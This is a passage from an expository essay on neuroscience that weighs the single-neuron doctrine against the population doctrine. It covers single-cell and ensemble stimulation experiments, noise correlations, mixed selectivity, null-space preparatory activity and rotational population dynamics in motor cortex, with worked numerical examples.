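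In 2020, Nick Robinson and colleagues extended the method to memory. Their mice ran along a virtual corridor and licked at one place for a reward, while the experimenters recorded place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when the animal is at a particular location. Activating a small number of cells that normally fired at the rewarded place made mice lick elsewhere in the corridor. *Striatal ensembles specify and control granular forelimb actions* (2025) applies a similar approach to movement, in the striatum, a deep brain structure that helps select actions. The experimenters trained a classifier to tell pushes from pulls using the recorded activity, then stimulated the cells with the largest weights while the animal was pushing or pulling. They chose these cells for their contribution to a population readout, but still had to stimulate them as individual cells.

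### One cell at a time

In 2004 Michael Brecht and colleagues showed that making a single pyramidal cell in a rat's motor cortex fire a train of spikes could set off a long series of small whisker movements. Pyramidal cells are the main excitatory cells of the cortex. More spikes made the movement start sooner, while the spikes' frequency affected its direction and size. The effect was much stronger in awake rats than in anaesthetised ones.

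In 2008, Arthur Houweling and Brecht tested whether a rat could report activity in a single cell of its barrel cortex. They trained rats to respond to weak electrical stimulation of the region, then used a fine pipette beside one neuron to make it fire a short train of spikes. The rats responded about 5 percentage points more often on these trials than on catch trials, which had no stimulation. The effect differed greatly between cells. It was weak for excitatory cells, and stronger but more variable for cells that appeared to be inhibitory. According to Dalgleish and colleagues, many individual cells in such experiments have no effect.

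Chengyu Li, Mu-ming Poo and Yang Dan reported in 2009 that repeated bursts of spikes in one cortical neuron could change the brain state of an anaesthetised rat. The rats' cortex alternated between activity resembling slow-wave sleep and activity resembling REM sleep, and the bursts could cause a switch in either direction. An electrode several millimetres away could detect the switch. Because the rats were unconscious, this is evidence about how far one neuron's influence can reach, but only indirect evidence about behaviour.

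### How far a cell stands out from the noise

A rough calculation shows why extra spikes from one neuron should be hard to detect, and why those from a few might be enough. Suppose some part of the brain adds up the spikes of 1,000 neurons, each firing an average of two spikes during the period that matters. If their spike counts are independent and follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean, the total has a mean and variance of 2,000, and a standard deviation of √2,000, or about 45 spikes. If stimulation makes one neuron fire 10 extra spikes, the signal-to-noise ratio is 10/45, or about 0.22. Stimulating about five neurons this way brings the ratio to 1.

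To predict behaviour from this, suppose the animal responds whenever the total exceeds a cut-off, set high enough that it responds on only 11 per cent of catch trials. Dalgleish and colleagues measured this false-alarm rate while training mice on large groups of cells. Adding 10 spikes would raise the response rate to about 16 per cent, an increase close to the 5 percentage points that Houweling and Brecht found. The agreement is partly luck, since the 1,000 neurons and two spikes are assumptions.

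The same calculation predicts that 14 cells firing 10 extra spikes each would make the animal respond on 97 per cent of trials, but the mice had barely begun to notice that many. One reason could be that neurons' noise is not independent. If every pair of neurons has a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of the sum is

*Nv*[1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*]

where *N* is the number of neurons and *v* is the variance of each one. With 1,000 neurons and a variance of two, even a tiny correlation makes a large difference.

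| Correlation between neurons | Noise in the sum (spikes) | Signal-to-noise ratio for one cell | Cells needed for a ratio of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0.22 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 148 | 0.07 | 15 |
| 0.15 | 549 | 0.02 | 55 |

With a correlation of 0.01, the predicted response rate is 39 per cent for 14 cells and 90 per cent for 37. This is closer to the mice's performance, but their response rate rose more steeply with the number of cells. With a correlation of 0.15, which physiologists have measured between some pairs of cells in MT, a reader of this kind could almost never detect a single cell.

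Some evidence also suggests that the brain does more than count spikes. In *A network model of the barrel cortex combined with a differentiator detector*, Bernardi, Doron and colleagues (2021) tried to explain a later experiment on single cells in rats. The rats did not respond more often when stimulation lasted longer, and responded only slightly more often when it was stronger, although both changes should increase responses if the brain adds up spikes. An irregular current made them respond much more often. In a simulated network of 2,600 neurons, a detector that tracked total activity could not reproduce these results. A detector that compared the activity with its value 10 milliseconds earlier, and so responded to sudden changes, reproduced several of them. Another possibility, suggested by earlier models, is that the brain gives extra weight to the stimulated cell or to the cells it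 connects to.

### Command neurons

In some animals, a single neuron can trigger an entire action. A sharp tap on a crayfish's abdomen excites its lateral giant neurons, and one spike in them produces a tail flip that throws the animal upward and forward. Their very thick axons conduct quickly and pass current directly to motor neurons. Each lateral giant is actually a chain of cells, one per body segment, but the electrical connections between the cells are so strong that they fire as a unit.

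Neurons of this kind are called command neurons. Irving Kupfermann and Klaudiusz Weiss proposed in 1978 that a true command neuron must be both sufficient and necessary for the behaviour. Firing it should produce the action, and silencing it should prevent the normal stimulus from triggering it. In 1981 Glenn Olson and Franklin Krasne found that the lateral giants pass both tests for the tail flip.

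Fish have a pair of giant cells in the hindbrain called Mauthner cells. A spike in one of them bends the body sharply to the opposite side at the start of an escape. But a fish without its Mauthner cells can still escape, usually a little later, because other hindbrain neurons start the turn. These other neurons also help adjust the angle of a normal escape. The Mauthner cell is therefore close to sufficient for the first bend, but it isn't necessary for escaping.

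The calculation for cortex does not apply to these cells, because their connections let one spike drive the muscles without competing against a thousand other inputs. This suits an escape, where a few milliseconds can matter more than precision. A defender of the neuron doctrine can cite the lateral giant as a case where one neuron and its connections explain most of an action. Nobody has found a cortical neuron with comparable control over a judgement such as which way dots are moving. Command neurons show that a single neuron can control an action, but we can infer little from them about how often this happens in cortex.

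### What detection proves

If a mouse reliably licks when an experimenter activates 37 cells, then activity in those cells can reach the parts of its brain that control licking. Houweling and Brecht's result gives weak support for the same conclusion about one cell. Both results count against the idea that the cortex always averages over so many neurons that a few cannot matter.

These experiments do not show that the brain uses so few cells in ordinary perception. The mice had learned to respond to artificial activity, and they improved with practice. For groups of 25 to 50 cells, Dalgleish and colleagues found that the average lick probability rose from 0.17 to 0.28 between sessions. The improvement was about the same whether the researchers stimulated the same cells on both days or different ones. The mice had apparently learned to notice extra activity in the region, whichever cells produced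 it. Cicmil and Krug describe a study in which monkeys that learned to detect weak stimulation of the primary visual cortex became worse at detecting real visual stimuli in the same part of the visual field. Retraining them on the visual stimuli reversed the change. This suggests that the artificial activity differed from what vision normally produces, and that the cortex had to adapt to detect it.

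Detection also doesn't show what a cell represents. Suppose a mouse licks when an experimenter activates cells tuned to one whisker. The mouse might feel a touch on that whisker, or something it has never felt before and has learned to associate with sugar water. People can describe what they experience, but their reports are inconsistent. In one study discussed by Cicmil and Krug, stimulating about two thirds of the face-selective sites tested in patients made them hallucinate faces or interfered with their naming of familiar faces. In another, stimulating a face area produced either nothing or a simple spot of light. We learn more about representation from the MT experiments because the monkeys chose between two directions, and the stimulated cells' preferred direction predicted which way the monkeys' choices would shift. The experiments on striped patterns have the same advantage.

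Removing cells provides a different test. *Columnar Lesions in Barrel Cortex Persistently Degrade Object Location Discrimination Performance* reports that mice with damage to the barrel cortex can still detect a touch but are worse at judging where an object is. In an earlier experiment, destroying tens of individual cells did not affect behaviour, but it used a detection task, which does not depend on the barrel cortex. The study suggests that judging an object's location with one whisker may depend on several hundred neurons. Even if mice can learn to detect the stimulation of 14 cells, a natural judgement that relies on the same area may need many more.

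### Neighbours that join in or fall silent

Defenders of the population doctrine can accept all these results but dispute what caused the behaviour. Making one neuron fire affects its neighbours within milliseconds, and those neurons affect others. Explaining the behaviour by the stimulated cell alone leaves out everything that happens between the light stimulus and the animal's lick.

Estimates of how many neighbours respond vary widely. *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks is achieved through anti-correlations* describes an experiment by Alex Kwan and Yang Dan in the mouse's visual cortex. Stimulating one cell activated only 20 of 1,152 other pyramidal cells, but 5 of 17 inhibitory cells of one type. Ribeiro, Vakili and colleagues (2026), in *Critical scaling of novelty in the cortex*, found a much larger effect in awake, resting mice. They stimulated 54 cells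 in the primary visual cortex, one at a time, while imaging 100 to 300 neighbours. Within 132 milliseconds, about 15 per cent of the neighbours fired more than before, and fewer than 1 per cent fired less. They estimated that a cell connects directly to fewer than 16 of 200 neighbours, so at least some of the activity must have passed through intermediate cells.

Doubling the number of spikes in the target cell increased its neighbours' response by only about a fifth. Even so, a classifier could use the other cells' activity to identify which cell the experimenters had stimulated, and they had to remove many of the most informative cells before it failed. Information about a single cell's spikes had therefore spread through the local population. But the mice had no task, so the experiment does not show whether any of this activity would have affected their behaviour.

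Other recent experiments suggest that the response depends on which cells are stimulated together and how many. In *Feature-specific inhibitory connectivity augments the accuracy of cortical representations* (2025), experimenters stimulated groups of cells in the mouse visual cortex that preferred the same orientation. The rest of the population shifted either toward activity typical of that orientation or away from it, depending on the size of the group. *Rapid rebalancing of co-tuned ensemble activity in the auditory cortex* (2025) describes a similar compensation, in which stimulating a few cells tuned to the same sound reduced the responses of others with that tuning. These results make it hard to predict a group's effect by adding up the effects of single cells, because the effect can reverse as the size of the group changes.

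*Recurrent pattern completion drives the neocortical representation of sensory inference* (2025) looked at illusory contours, edges that we see only because the surrounding shapes imply them. Some cells in the mouse's visual cortex respond to these edges. Stimulating a group of them with light made other cells complete the pattern of activity that the illusion normally produces. Carrillo-Reid and colleagues had seen something similar when stimulating two cells set off a whole ensemble. Those who favour population-level explanations would say the two cells had this effect only because they pushed the population into a state it already tended to enter. A defender of the neuron doctrine would reply that the other cells joined in because of particular synapses, so the two cells and their connections still explain the result.

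For arbitrary groups of cells, the evidence favours the stimulated cells over their neighbours as the explanation of behaviour. Dalgleish and colleagues found that stimulation suppressed some neighbours and activated others, but only suppression increased with the number of target cells. The overall balance between activated and suppressed cells stayed close to its level on catch trials. On trials not used to fit the model, the number of active target cells explained about 66 per cent of the variation in the mice's licking. Suppression of the neighbours explained about 1 per cent, and their activation had no predictive value.

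This result is limited to the small patch of the upper cortical layers that the microscope could see. The target cells may still have worked by recruiting a population elsewhere, perhaps in the motor cortex or the striatum. Until recently, holographic stimulation could reach only one or two square millimetres of the brain at a time. *Probing inter-areal computations with a two-photon holographic mesoscope* (2026) describes a system that combines holographic stimulation with a microscope that can image up to 25 square millimetres, so experimenters can stimulate chosen cells in one area and follow the effects in others.

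## Why did many neuroscientists turn to populations?

In 1949 the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that the brain works with groups of cells, which he called cell assemblies. He suggested that the connections between cells strengthen when the cells are repeatedly active together, until exciting some of the group excites the rest. Activity can then keep circulating after the stimulus has gone, and Hebb thought it might carry a memory or a thought. Ebitz and Hayden count him as a forerunner of the population doctrine, because nobody could understand the circulating activity by studying each cell in isolation. Hebb had almost no recordings to support his idea. The evidence that later persuaded physiologists came partly from single-cell recordings that were hard to interpret one cell at a time.

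### Broad tuning and the population vector

Apostolos Georgopoulos, Andrew Schwartz and Ronald Kettner recorded from the arm area of the motor cortex while monkeys reached from a central button to one of eight others around it. In 1986 they reported that no cell fired for only one or two neighbouring directions. A typical cell fired fastest for one preferred direction and gradually less for others:

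*d* = *b* + *k* cos *θ*

Here *d* is the firing rate, *b* is the cell's middle rate, *k* is the size of the effect of direction, and *θ* is the angle between the movement and the preferred direction. A reach 60 degrees to either side of the preferred direction still produces half the maximum increase. Because the rate is the same on both sides, one cell's firing is not enough to determine where the arm is going, yet monkeys aim their arms precisely.

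The three physiologists showed that the direction could be recovered by adding up the cells' contributions. Each cell contributes an arrow along its preferred direction, **C**ᵢ, with a length equal to the change in its firing rate. If the rate falls below *b*, the arrow points the opposite way. The sum of the arrows is the population vector:

**P** = Σ (*dᵢ* − *bᵢ*) **C**ᵢ

Suppose four cells prefer right, up, left and down on a flat surface. Each has *b* = 20 and *k* = 10, and the arm moves 30 degrees above rightward.

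| Preferred direction | Firing rate | Change in rate | Rightward part of arrow | Upward part of arrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right (0°) | 28.7 | +8.7 | 8.7 | 0 |
| Up (90°) | 25.0 | +5.0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Left (180°) | 11.3 | −8.7 | 8.7 | 0 |
| Down (270°) | 15.0 | −5.0 | 0 | 5.0 |

The arrows add up to about 17.3 rightward and 10 upward, a direction of 30 degrees, which no cell prefers. Without the cell that prefers down, the answer would be 16 degrees. The method is reliable only if the preferred directions cover the space evenly, as they roughly did in the monkeys.

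In *Primate Motor Cortex and Free Arm Movements to Visual Targets*, Georgopoulos, Kettner and Schwartz (1988) applied the method to 475 cells from two monkeys. The population vector pointed, on average, 14.6 degrees away from the actual movement. In one example, it already pointed the right way 160 milliseconds before the arm moved. Its direction varied less as they included more cells, but the gains levelled off at about 150 cells. The average error also depended on how they weighted the firing rates, ranging from 9.8 to 34.9 degrees across twelve weighting schemes.

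This challenges the view that a few highly selective cells specify a movement. It is less of a challenge to the neuron doctrine in general, because each cell still has its own preferred direction and the population vector is a sum of single-cell contributions. The population was also partly artificial, because Georgopoulos and colleagues estimated the effect of trial-to-trial variation by simulating each cell's variation separately, as if no two cells fluctuated together.

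### Noise that neurons share

When a monkey sees the same stimulus repeatedly, a neuron fires more on some trials than on others, and its neighbours often fire more on the same trials. This shared variation is called noise correlation. *Neural population coding* distinguishes it from signal correlation, which measures how similar two neurons' average responses are across stimuli. *Correlated neuronal discharge rate and its implications for psychophysical performance* (Zohary, Shadlen and Newsome, 1994) reported an average noise correlation of 0.12 between neurons recorded simultaneously in pairs.

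That sounds too weak to matter, but it severely limits what averaging can achieve. Suppose *N* neurons each have a variance of *σ*², and every pair has a correlation of *ρ*, so the covariance of each pair is *ρσ*². The formula given earlier for the variance of a sum comes from adding *N* variances and *N*(*N* − 1) covariances, since each pair counts twice. Dividing the sum by *N* to get the average divides the variance by *N*²:

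[*Nσ*² + *N*(*N* − 1)*ρσ*²] / *N*² = *σ*²[1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*] / *N*

With no correlation, this is *σ*²/*N*, which keeps shrinking as *N* grows, but with any positive correlation it never falls below *ρσ*². At *ρ* = 0.1, the variance of the average is 0.19*σ*² for ten neurons, 0.109*σ*² for a hundred and 0.101*σ*² for a thousand. Averaging ten independent neurons would already reduce it to 0.1*σ*², which is the limit for any number of neurons with this correlation. At *ρ* = 0.12, the limit is equivalent to averaging about eight independent neurons. This supports Britten and colleagues' suggestion that shared noise limited the monkeys' performance in the moving-dot task.

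Shared noise gave physiologists a reason to record many cells at once. Two populations with identical tuning curves and equally noisy cells can carry different amounts of information because the noise is shared in one and independent in the other. Physiologists could not detect this difference by recording each cell separately.

Correlations can also help. Suppose that changing the stimulus from A to B makes each of two neurons fire five more spikes. The best way to tell A from B is to add the two rates, and the variance of the sum is 2*σ*²(1 + *ρ*). If the change instead makes one neuron fire five more and the other five fewer, it is best to subtract one rate from the other, and the variance of the difference is 2*σ*²(1 − *ρ*). The signal is ten spikes in both cases, but with a correlation of 0.2 the variance is 2.4*σ*² in the first and 1.6*σ*² in the second. In state space, only noise along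 the line joining the points for A and B makes them harder to distinguish.

According to the theory tested in *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations*, only noise along the signal's direction limits the information in a very large population. The experimenters recorded hundreds of neurons at once in the primary visual cortex of awake mice and found that noise correlations reduced the information about which way a pattern was drifting. Researchers often test for such effects by shuffling the trials, so that each neuron's response comes from a different presentation of the same stimulus. This removes the noise correlations but leaves each neuron's tuning intact. In a model of the retina in *Information Geometry of the Retinal Representation Manifold*, shuffling made stimuli easier to tell apart at every population size.

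*Constraints on the design of neuromorphic circuits* (2022) concludes that studies of living brains most often find harmful correlations and relatively rarely find beneficial ones. However, *Strong, but not weak, noise correlations are beneficial for population coding* (2024) simulated two neurons with the kind of noise that theorists had designed to be as harmful as possible. When this noise was strong enough, it increased the information the pair carried, because the neurons' response curves bend.

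### Information that averages conceal

Cells in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, often respond to several aspects of a task at once, which neuroscientists call mixed selectivity. *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (Rigotti, Barak and colleagues, 2013) studied recordings from monkeys that had to remember two objects in order. In the recognition task, the monkey judged whether a second sequence matched the first. In the recall task, it picked out the two objects by looking at them in the right order. A cell might respond to an object mainly when it came first, and mainly in one of the two tasks.

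Rigotti and colleagues adjusted the data so that each neuron's average response was the same in both tasks, which removed any ordinary tuning to the task, but they could still decode the task from the population. An example with two hypothetical neurons shows how this is possible.

| Object and task | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, recognition | 20 | 20 |
| A, recall | 20 | 10 |
| B, recognition | 10 | 10 |
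| B, recall | 10 | 20 |

Both neurons fire at an average of 15 spikes per second in each task, so neither is tuned to the task. But the task is recognition when their rates are equal and recall when they differ.

A downstream cell that applied a cut-off to a weighted sum of these two rates could not make this distinction. In state space, the four responses are the corners of a square, with recognition at two opposite corners and recall at the other two, so no straight line separates recognition from recall. A third neuron that fired only for object A in recognition would lift one corner off the square. A plane could then divide the corners into any two groups, including recognition and recall.

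This is the advantage of higher dimensionality, which means that the responses vary in more independent directions. If every neuron added separate effects of the object and the task, the four responses would vary in at most two dimensions, no matter how many neurons there were. Neurons that respond to particular combinations of object and task add dimensions, which lets downstream cells group the same situations in more ways.

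Rigotti and colleagues estimated dimensionality by counting how many such groupings a set of linear classifiers could learn. The classifiers could learn fewer on trials where the monkey made a mistake. Ebitz and Hayden point out that classifiers also fail when responses are noisier, and that other studies have found dimensionality rising when animals explore. Rigotti's group could still decode the objects on error trials, which counts against a general increase in noise, but noise might hide signals about combinations more easily.

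Later, *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* reported a similar pattern in mice that had to turn left or right depending on the combination of two cues. In the retrosplenial cortex, an area involved in navigation, information per cell about the combination was 86 per cent lower on mistaken trials than on correct trials with the same cues. A defender of the neuron doctrine might welcome this per-cell measure, because single cells do carry information about combinations. An experimenter can find that information by testing every combination instead of averaging over one of the variables.

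Neurons can mix some kinds of information while keeping others separate. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* describes recordings from the parietal cortex of a paralysed patient who attempted or imagined movements. Different groups of cells represented the hand and the shoulder, but within each group the cells mixed information about the side of the body and whether the movement was attempted or imagined.

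### Recording more cells at once

These questions became easier to study as physiologists learned to record more cells together.

| Period | Method | Neurons recorded together |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s to 1980s | One fine electrode | Usually one, sometimes a few |
| 1990s | Bundles and arrays of electrodes | Tens, and up to about 150 |
| 2000s | Two-photon calcium imaging | Hundreds |
| 2010s | Faster calcium imaging | About 10,000 in mouse cortex, and most of the roughly 100,000 in a larval zebrafish |
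| From 2017 | Neuropixels probes | Hundreds per probe |
| 2021 | Calcium imaging across much of the mouse cortex | Up to about a million |

Calcium imaging covers the most cells, but calcium rises and falls more slowly than spikes, and the recording of a million neurons sampled each one only about twice a second. A Neuropixels probe, a thin silicon needle with hundreds of recording sites along it, detects the timing of individual spikes, but software then has to assign each spike to a cell.

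In 2025 the International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration between research groups in several countries, published a map of activity across 279 areas of the mouse brain. Twelve laboratories had trained 139 mice on the same visual decision task and inserted Neuropixels probes 699 times. The map combined many separate recordings, which together contained 621,733 units, of which 75,708 passed strict tests for being well-isolated single neurons. Each insertion yielded an average of about 890 units, including 108 well-isolated ones. Activity related to the coming movement appeared almost everywhere the groups looked.

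For Ebitz and Hayden, whether a study follows the population doctrine depends on whether the researcher treats the neurons as separate items or as a sample of one joint pattern, not on how many neurons the study records. They note that some important population studies recorded few neurons at once, while some researchers with very large recordings analyzed one neuron at a time.

### The doctrine and its vocabulary

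Yuste argues that groups of neurons produce states that nobody can identify by studying one cell at a time. A cortical neuron has thousands of inputs, most of them weak, and he compares its influence to one vote in a democracy. Saxena and Cunningham (2019), in *Towards the neural population doctrine*, describe populations as "the essential unit of computation in many brain regions". They base this on research into shared variability, decoding, the dynamics of neural activity and artificial neural networks. Their claim allows for circuits where single cells matter more, such as the one behind the crayfish's tail flip.

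Ebitz and Hayden organise the doctrine around five concepts, including the state space and the manifold, which is the part of that space the activity occupies. For instance, if two pools of neurons inhibit each other, one is usually active while the other is quiet, so the activity stays near a line and rarely enters the region where both are highly active.

A coding dimension is a direction in state space along which activity varies with something of interest, such as the colour of an object. Untuned neurons can contribute to it. Suppose one neuron's rate is a signal plus some noise, and another's is only the same noise. The second neuron's tuning curve is flat, but subtracting its rate from the first neuron's leaves only the signal. In 2010, Marlene Cohen and John Maunsell used a coding dimension to estimate where a monkey was attending from the activity on a single trial. The estimate predicted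 whether the animal would notice a subtle change in the picture.

A subspace is a smaller set of dimensions within the state space, such as those that carry information about colour. *The geometry of cognition* (Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool, 2026) distinguishes it from a manifold. A subspace is flat, and researchers define it by the method they use to find it, whereas a manifold may be curved, and its shape should reappear in other recordings. Dynamics, the last of the five concepts, concerns the forces that move activity from one state to the next.

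### Finding a subspace

Principal component analysis is the standard way to find a subspace that holds most of the variation in a recording. The researcher subtracts each neuron's average rate, then calculates how strongly each pair of neurons varies together to form a table called the covariance matrix. The eigenvectors of this matrix, called principal components, are directions at right angles to one another, and the eigenvalue of each is the variance along it. The first component has the most variance, the second has the most of what remains, and so on.

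For example, suppose the firing rates of two neurons each have a variance of 5, and their covariance is 4. The first component is the diagonal along which both rates rise together, with a variance of 5 + 4 = 9. The second is the diagonal along which one rises as the other falls, with a variance of 5 − 4 = 1. Keeping only the first component would preserve 90 per cent of the variance with one axis instead of two.

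But the method doesn't use any information about the task. If the difference between the two neurons' activity signalled which way the animal would turn, and their sum reflected only how alert it was, the researcher would have kept the measure of alertness and discarded the information about the turn. Ebitz and Hayden describe alternative methods that choose axes by how well those axes predict a task variable.

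### Activity that does not move the arm

Neurons in the motor cortex become active well before a movement begins, while the animal holds still and its muscles are quiet. According to *Cortical activity in the null space* (Lebedev, 2017), the usual explanation was that this preparatory activity is a version of the activity during movement that is too weak to move the muscles. *Cortical activity in the null space* (Kaufman, Churchland and colleagues, 2014) proposed instead that the effects of different neurons on the muscles cancel out.

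Suppose a muscle's activity depends on the sum of two neurons' rates. If one neuron fires ten spikes per second more and the other ten fewer, the cortex has changed its state but the muscle's input is the same. More generally, if **r** is the vector of firing rates and a matrix **W** converts it into muscle activity **m**, then

**m** = **Wr**

and any change Δ**r** for which **W**Δ**r** = 0 leaves the muscles alone. All such changes together form the null space. If six dimensions of neural activity control three dimensions of muscle activity, the null space has three dimensions.

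Kaufman and colleagues estimated how cortical activity related to muscle activity during reaches, then applied that estimate to the period when the monkeys were waiting to move. Preparatory activity lay mostly in the null space. A random direction in six dimensions has on average half its variance in any three of them, so only the amount above half counts as evidence. The same arrangement seemed to limit how much preparatory activity passed from the premotor cortex to the primary motor cortex.

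This is one of the better arguments for the population doctrine, because whether a neuron's extra spikes move the arm depends on how the other neurons are firing. A defender of the neuron doctrine can still point out that **W** summarises connections between particular cells.

The null-space explanation may not hold everywhere. Darlington and Lisberger (2020), in *Mechanisms that allow cortical preparatory activity without inappropriate movement*, studied an area that helps monkeys follow moving objects with their eyes. Preparatory firing in this area predicted the eye movement that followed, and they take this as evidence against a null space. They suggest that the area's output adjusts how strongly vision drives the eyes, so the output can rise before a movement without moving the eyes. *Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making* applied the null-space analysis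 to many brain regions in mice that licked to report a decision, and found that preparatory patterns were distinct from those during the lick.

### What the brain uses

The objection that decodable information may go unused also applies to population vectors and principal components. Georgopoulos and his colleagues calculated the population vector themselves, and nothing in their recordings shows that the spinal cord computes a similar sum. Ebitz and Hayden accept the general point. Experimenters can decode the value of an option from many brain areas, but other areas may not use that signal, which could be a by-product of choosing. The same doubt applies to the widespread movement signals in the International Brain Laboratory's recordings, since it is unlikely that every area with such a signal helps produce the movement.

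Low dimensionality can also come from the experiment, because a simple task can make a complicated network's activity look simple. If a monkey makes eight different reaches and the researcher averages the activity at one moment over repeats of each reach, the result is eight points. Eight points always fit in a flat space of seven dimensions or fewer, whether the recording includes a hundred neurons or a million.

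The null space is more likely than most subspaces to matter to the animal, because Kaufman and colleagues defined it by its relation to the muscles. But they inferred that relation from recordings too. A direct test would change the activity by equal amounts inside and outside the null space, and check whether only the change outside it moved the arm.

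## How can the movement of population activity amount to a computation?

The null space doesn't explain why activity changes in the first place. For that, defenders of the population doctrine turn to dynamics, the rules that move activity from state to state. Vyas, Golub and colleagues (2020), in *Computation Through Neural Population Dynamics*, call their version of this idea computation through dynamics. A population starts in some state, inputs push it, and the rules carry it to a state that serves as the answer, such as a decision or a command to the muscles. They write the rules as

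d**x**/d*t* = **F**(**x**, **u**)

Here **x** is the vector of firing rates, a point in state space, and **u** is the input from elsewhere. The function **F** gives the point's velocity at each location. **F** depends on the connections between the neurons and on how each neuron responds. Someone who knew **F**, the starting state and the inputs could predict the whole path.

Vyas and colleagues compare population activity to a pendulum, whose state consists of its position and velocity. A photograph of the pendulum at its lowest point shows its position but not which way it is swinging. Likewise, a neuron's firing rate alone is usually not enough to predict what that neuron will do next.

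### Fixed points and the directions around them

A fixed point is a state where **F** is zero, so the activity stays put. If the activity returns there after any small push, the point is an attractor. Near a fixed point **x**\*, researchers can usually replace **F** with a linear approximation, a step called linearisation:

d(δ**x**)/d*t* = **A** δ**x**

Here δ**x** is a small displacement from the fixed point. Each entry of the matrix **A** describes how a small change in one neuron's rate affects how fast another neuron's rate changes.

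The eigenvectors of **A** are directions in which a displacement grows or shrinks without turning. Over a time *t*, a displacement along an eigenvector with eigenvalue *λ* is multiplied by e^(*λt*), so it shrinks if *λ* is negative, grows if *λ* is positive, and stays the same if *λ* is zero. A fixed point with both negative and positive eigenvalues is a saddle. Eigenvalues can also come in complex pairs, with imaginary parts *ω* and −*ω*, and then the activity rotates by *ω* radians per unit of time.

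A line attractor is a line of fixed points. The eigenvalue along the line is zero and the others are negative, so a push along the line lasts but any other push fades. A population can therefore hold a continuously varying quantity, such as a running total. In the fly's sense of direction, the fixed points form a ring.

### Two units that add up their input

Two units are enough to make a line attractor. Suppose that

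d**x**/d*t* = −**x** + **Wx** + **u**

where every entry of **W** is 0.5. The term −**x** is a leak. Without connections or input, each unit's activity would fall to 37 per cent of its starting value in one unit of time. With the connections, each unit also receives half of its own activity and half of the other's. Adding and subtracting the two equations gives

d(*x*₁ + *x*₂)/d*t* = *u*₁ + *u*₂

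d(*x*₁ − *x*₂)/d*t* = −(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + (*u*₁ − *u*₂)

In the first equation, the feedback exactly cancels the leak, so the sum accumulates input and keeps it. In the second equation, the feedback terms cancel each other and only the leak remains. The eigenvalues are therefore 0 along the direction (1, 1) and −1 along (1, −1).

Suppose both units start at zero, and unit 1 alone receives an input of 1 until time 2.

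| Time | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 2 (input ends) | 1.43 | 0.57 | 2 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 1.16 | 0.84 | 2 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 1.06 | 0.94 | 2 | 0.12 |
| 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 | 0.01 |

After the input ends, unit 1 loses activity and unit 2 gains it, but their sum stays at 2. If unit 1 then receives an input of −1 for one unit of time, both units settle at 0.5. Their sum now equals the total input over time, and their activity no longer shows which unit received it. Movement through state space can therefore amount to a computation when the position along one direction gives the result and the dynamics erase everything else.

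The memory depends on precise connections. If every weight were 0.49, the eigenvalue along (1, 1) would be −0.02, and the total would fall to 37 per cent of its starting value in 50 units of time, or half a second for cells with a time constant of 10 milliseconds. If every weight were 0.51, the total would grow without any input.

### Rotations in the motor cortex

Physiologists argued for decades about which aspect of movement neurons in the motor cortex represent. A neuron's preferred direction can reverse during a single reach, and its tuning while the animal prepares to move is almost uncorrelated with its tuning during the movement. In *Neural population dynamics during reaching*, Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues (2012) suggested that the neurons belong to a dynamical system that generates movement, and that their tuning is incidental. Many animals produce rhythmic movements with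 rhythmic neural activity, so the researchers looked for similar activity during reaching, even though reaching is not rhythmic.

They recorded 469 single neurons in four monkeys, mostly at different times, and another 364 units through electrode arrays in two of the monkeys. Each dataset covered between 27 and 108 kinds of reach. The experimenters averaged each neuron's rate over repeats of a reach, then subtracted its average over all reaches, so only the differences between reaches remained. They reduced these to six dimensions with principal component analysis and fitted the equation d**x**/d*t* = **Mx**, allowing only matrices that describe pure rotation. In two dimensions, the equation becomes

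d*x*₁/d*t* = −*ωx*₂ and d*x*₂/d*t* = *ωx*₁

A positive first coordinate makes the second rise, and a positive second coordinate makes the first fall, so the state circles the origin at a constant distance. Six dimensions can hold three such rotations in separate planes. The method, jPCA, finds the plane where the fitted rotation is fastest.

In the first 200 milliseconds after preparatory activity changed to movement activity, the population state rotated in the same direction for every reach, even when the arm moved in opposite directions or around an obstacle. The preparatory state determined where on the circle the rotation began and how large it was. On average, the main plane accounted for 28 per cent of the variance. Two or three planes with rotations at different speeds typically accounted for 50 to 70 per cent.

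This could explain why single cells are confusing. If a neuron's rate follows the population state's position along one axis, the reaches that excite it most during preparation will excite it least after the state has rotated half a turn. The neuron's preferred direction seems to reverse, even though the rule governing the population has not changed.

Rotations can also produce a movement that is not rhythmic. Churchland and colleagues modelled the activity of a shoulder muscle as the sum of two brief oscillations, at 2.8 and 0.3 cycles per second in one dataset. The frequencies stayed the same across reaches, but the amplitudes, starting phases and baseline were fitted separately for each reach. The fits correlated with the recorded muscle activity at 0.97 to 0.99. This shows that such a scheme is possible, but a model with five adjustable numbers per reach could fit many smooth curves.

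Comparing fast and slow reaches gives better evidence, because the scheme makes an unexpected prediction. If the frequencies are fixed, the rotations should be larger for fast reaches but no faster, even though the arm moves faster. The rotations were larger for fast reaches, as predicted. They were also slightly slower, at 8.8 radians per second against 9.8 for slow reaches in one monkey, and 12.2 against 13.5 in another.

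The experimenters also applied jPCA to simulated neurons tuned to the hand's velocity, and to others tuned to a mixture of its position, velocity, acceleration and jerk. The activity of neither population rotated consistently, and neither did the recorded muscle activity. This counts against the idea that any population with complicated responses will appear to rotate.

### Rotation or sequence?

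In 2019 Mikhail Lebedev and colleagues reanalysed these recordings in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings*. They found that rotations appear when neurons peak in firing one after another, in the same order across conditions. Simple simulations with this property also produced rotations, even without any realistic features of the motor cortex.

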